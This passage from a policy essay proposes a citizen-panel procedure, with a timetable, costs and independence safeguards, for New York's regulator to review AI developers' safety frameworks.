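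Independent evaluators can explain the evidence to a panel so that it doesn't have to rely on the company alone. The Binghamton centre could do this, as could the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI. AVERI has raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage says these donors want more accountability, which is plausible, but panel members should know who the donors are. The FRONTIER Act would require a federal watchdog to report every year on whether AI auditors are still independent of the companies they audit.

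A regulator can avoid months of recruitment for each consultation by keeping a standing panel of residents who serve a fixed term, learn the basics once and give advice when it is needed. Members who serve for years may start to think like insiders, so terms should be short.

These methods are too slow for a company that plans to release a model next week. They work better for the safety framework, which sets the conditions for many releases and which developers must review at least once a year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York and California require identical frameworks, so advice on a framework in New York should also be useful in California.

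### A hypothetical consultation on one safety framework

Suppose the framework of a hypothetical developer, Company A, forbids the release of a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon unless the model's safeguards have passed certain tests. The company has redacted most of the details of those tests, and the framework is vague about whether employees can use the model before the safeguards pass.

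DIGIT asks members, "What should Company A have to show before it releases such a model or uses it internally, and does its framework require this?" Members can answer that no evidence would be enough.

| Week | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | DIGIT publishes the draft question, the framework, the reasons for each redaction and a log of its contacts with Company A |
| 1–3 | Anyone can comment on the question, and six panel members settle the final wording |
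| 2–6 | Two public representatives read the unredacted framework, and three evaluators prepare a briefing |
| 4–9 | DIGIT takes written comments |
| 10 | The panel meets for a weekend to hear the briefing, Company A and its critics |
| 12 | The panel meets again to question witnesses, discuss and vote |
| 13 | Company A and DIGIT check the draft report for factual errors and secrets |
| 14 | The organiser publishes the report |
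| 18 | Company A replies |
| 22 | DIGIT replies |

**Participants.** Forty residents take part, drawn from a standing panel of 80 who serve for two years. Nobody who works for an AI developer or has a large shareholding in one can join. Five public interest groups receive grants to prepare evidence. California and Illinois send observers, who can report the findings to their own states. An outside organiser that has not recently worked for an AI developer runs the meetings. New York has no equivalent of France's National Commission for Public Debate, so the state comptroller, whom voters elect separately from the governor, could choose the organiser.

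The cost figures below are assumptions. They include the full cost of recruiting the standing panel, although later consultations would share that cost.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members | 40 people for four days at $250 a day, plus $900 each for travel, rooms and meals | $76,000 |
| Recruitment | 20,000 letters at $1.50 | $30,000 |
| Organiser | Two managers for five months at $10,000 a month each, five facilitators for four days at $1,200 a day each, and $30,000 for venues and recording | $154,000 |
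| Public representatives | Two people for 150 hours each at $300 an hour | $90,000 |
| Evaluators | Three people for 80 hours each at $300 an hour | $72,000 |
| Grants to public interest groups | Five at $15,000 | $75,000 |
| DIGIT staff | Two people for five months at $15,000 a month each | $150,000 |
| Contingency | 10% | $64,700 |
| Total | | $711,700 |

Two consultations a year would cost about $1.4 million, or 14% of the $10.4 million in the state budget. If seven large developers split this equally through the levy, each would pay about $200,000 a year, which is 0.04% of the revenue of a company that only just qualifies as large. Company A would pay the same as the others whether or not its framework was under review. DIGIT would set the amount before the consultation began, so the company couldn't withhold money if it disliked the organiser or the result.

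The levy can cover only the cost of "administering the obligations imposed by this article", and the Act imposes no obligation to consult, so a developer could refuse to pay. DIGIT should therefore start with a regulation that creates the procedure, gives it access to unredacted frameworks and requires both replies. The Act lets DIGIT add "reporting or publication requirements" that improve safety and transparency, but a court might not read those words broadly enough to allow such a regulation.

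Writing the procedure into the Act would be safer. The legislature may soon have a chance to do so, since lawmakers proposed a "RAISE Act 2.0" in November 2026 with daily fines and annual outside audits, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

Company A can comment on the question and submit evidence on the same terms as everyone else. It speaks for 45 minutes at the first weekend, and its critics get the same time. It must answer the panel's written questions within a week and can't contact panel members outside the meetings. DIGIT staff can still talk to the company, but they publish a summary of any conversation about the framework within three working days, as Japan's nuclear regulator does for its meetings. The quarterly risk summaries remain confidential, and these rules don't delay urgent incident reports.

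Panel members write their own recommendations, including any minority view, and the organiser writes the account of the discussion. The two public representatives publish a short statement on each important redaction, saying that the hidden material supports the company's claim, that it doesn't, or that they can't tell. In week 13 Company A can point out errors and secrets but can't rewrite the conclusions. The organiser publishes Company A's requested corrections, with any secrets removed. If DIGIT deletes a passage for security reasons, it marks the gap and gives the reason.

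**The duty to respond.** Company A must accept or reject each recommendation addressed to it and explain why. DIGIT then does the same, and also tells the panel whether it will issue guidance, propose a regulation, pass a concern to the attorney general or recommend a change in the law. DIGIT can't order Company A to rewrite its framework, because the Act gives it no power to approve or reject frameworks. Panel members will feel cheated if they aren't told this at the start.

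### The design against the independence checklist

| Question | Answer in the design | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question? | DIGIT drafts it and panel members settle the wording | DIGIT still chooses which company to examine |
| Who pays for it? | All large developers, through a levy fixed in advance | Developers could sue over the levy or lobby to cut it |
| Who meets the regulator beforehand? | Company A, with a public log of contacts about the framework | The log doesn't reveal what is in the quarterly risk summaries |
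| Who takes part? | Residents chosen by lottery, and groups with grants | People outside New York have no vote |
| Who supplies the facts? | Company A, the evaluators and the public representatives | Most of the tests are still the company's own |
| Who runs the meeting? | An organiser chosen by the comptroller | Few organisers may know the subject and have no AI clients |
| Who writes the record? | Panel members and the organiser | DIGIT can delete passages for security |
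| Who must answer the result? | Company A within four weeks and DIGIT within eight | Both can reject everything if they give reasons |

The fifth question has the least satisfactory answer, because public representatives can't evaluate a test that nobody ran, even if they can find out that a company left an awkward result out of its published framework. Independent audits would help, but New York dropped them from the Act.

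### Objections

Company A might release several models in the twenty-two weeks before DIGIT replies. The consultation wouldn't delay them, because the existing framework stays in force throughout, but a critic could fairly object that the panel's advice might arrive after the release of the model that prompted it. If Company A changes the framework during the consultation, DIGIT should show the panel the new text and let it comment on both versions. If there is an urgent danger, DIGIT should contact the attorney general or the police without waiting for a panel.

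The cost would be a small problem for the developers but a larger one for DIGIT. Reviewing all seven frameworks every year would cost about $5 million, nearly half of DIGIT's current budget, and occupy several staff in an office that is still hiring. Reviewing two a year is more realistic, although each company would then be reviewed only about once every three or four years. DIGIT could first review the frameworks with the most redactions or the least outside testing. It could also begin with a single trial and publish what it cost.

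The most serious objection is that a public representative might leak a company's secrets. Other developers would then redact more and might go to court to stop the next consultation. To limit this risk, only two people outside DIGIT would see the unredacted framework. They would read it in a secure room, could not take copies, and would be personally liable for a breach. A leak would also do much less damage than the theft of a model, because a framework contains procedures and thresholds, not the model itself. Some risk would remain, but the alternative is to accept every redaction on the company's word, which would let a company hide bad results.

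Panel members would have to decide how sure a company should be that its safeguards work, whether its own staff should get an exception, and who should hear about a failure. Critics will also object that ordinary people know too little about AI, but engineers have no special authority on these questions. Most members couldn't design a test for biological weapons risk, and the procedure doesn't ask them to. They do need to understand what a test can and can't establish, and four days may not be enough for that. The organiser should therefore quiz them on the main facts before the vote and publish the results, so that DIGIT can give less weight to a recommendation that rests on a misunderstanding.
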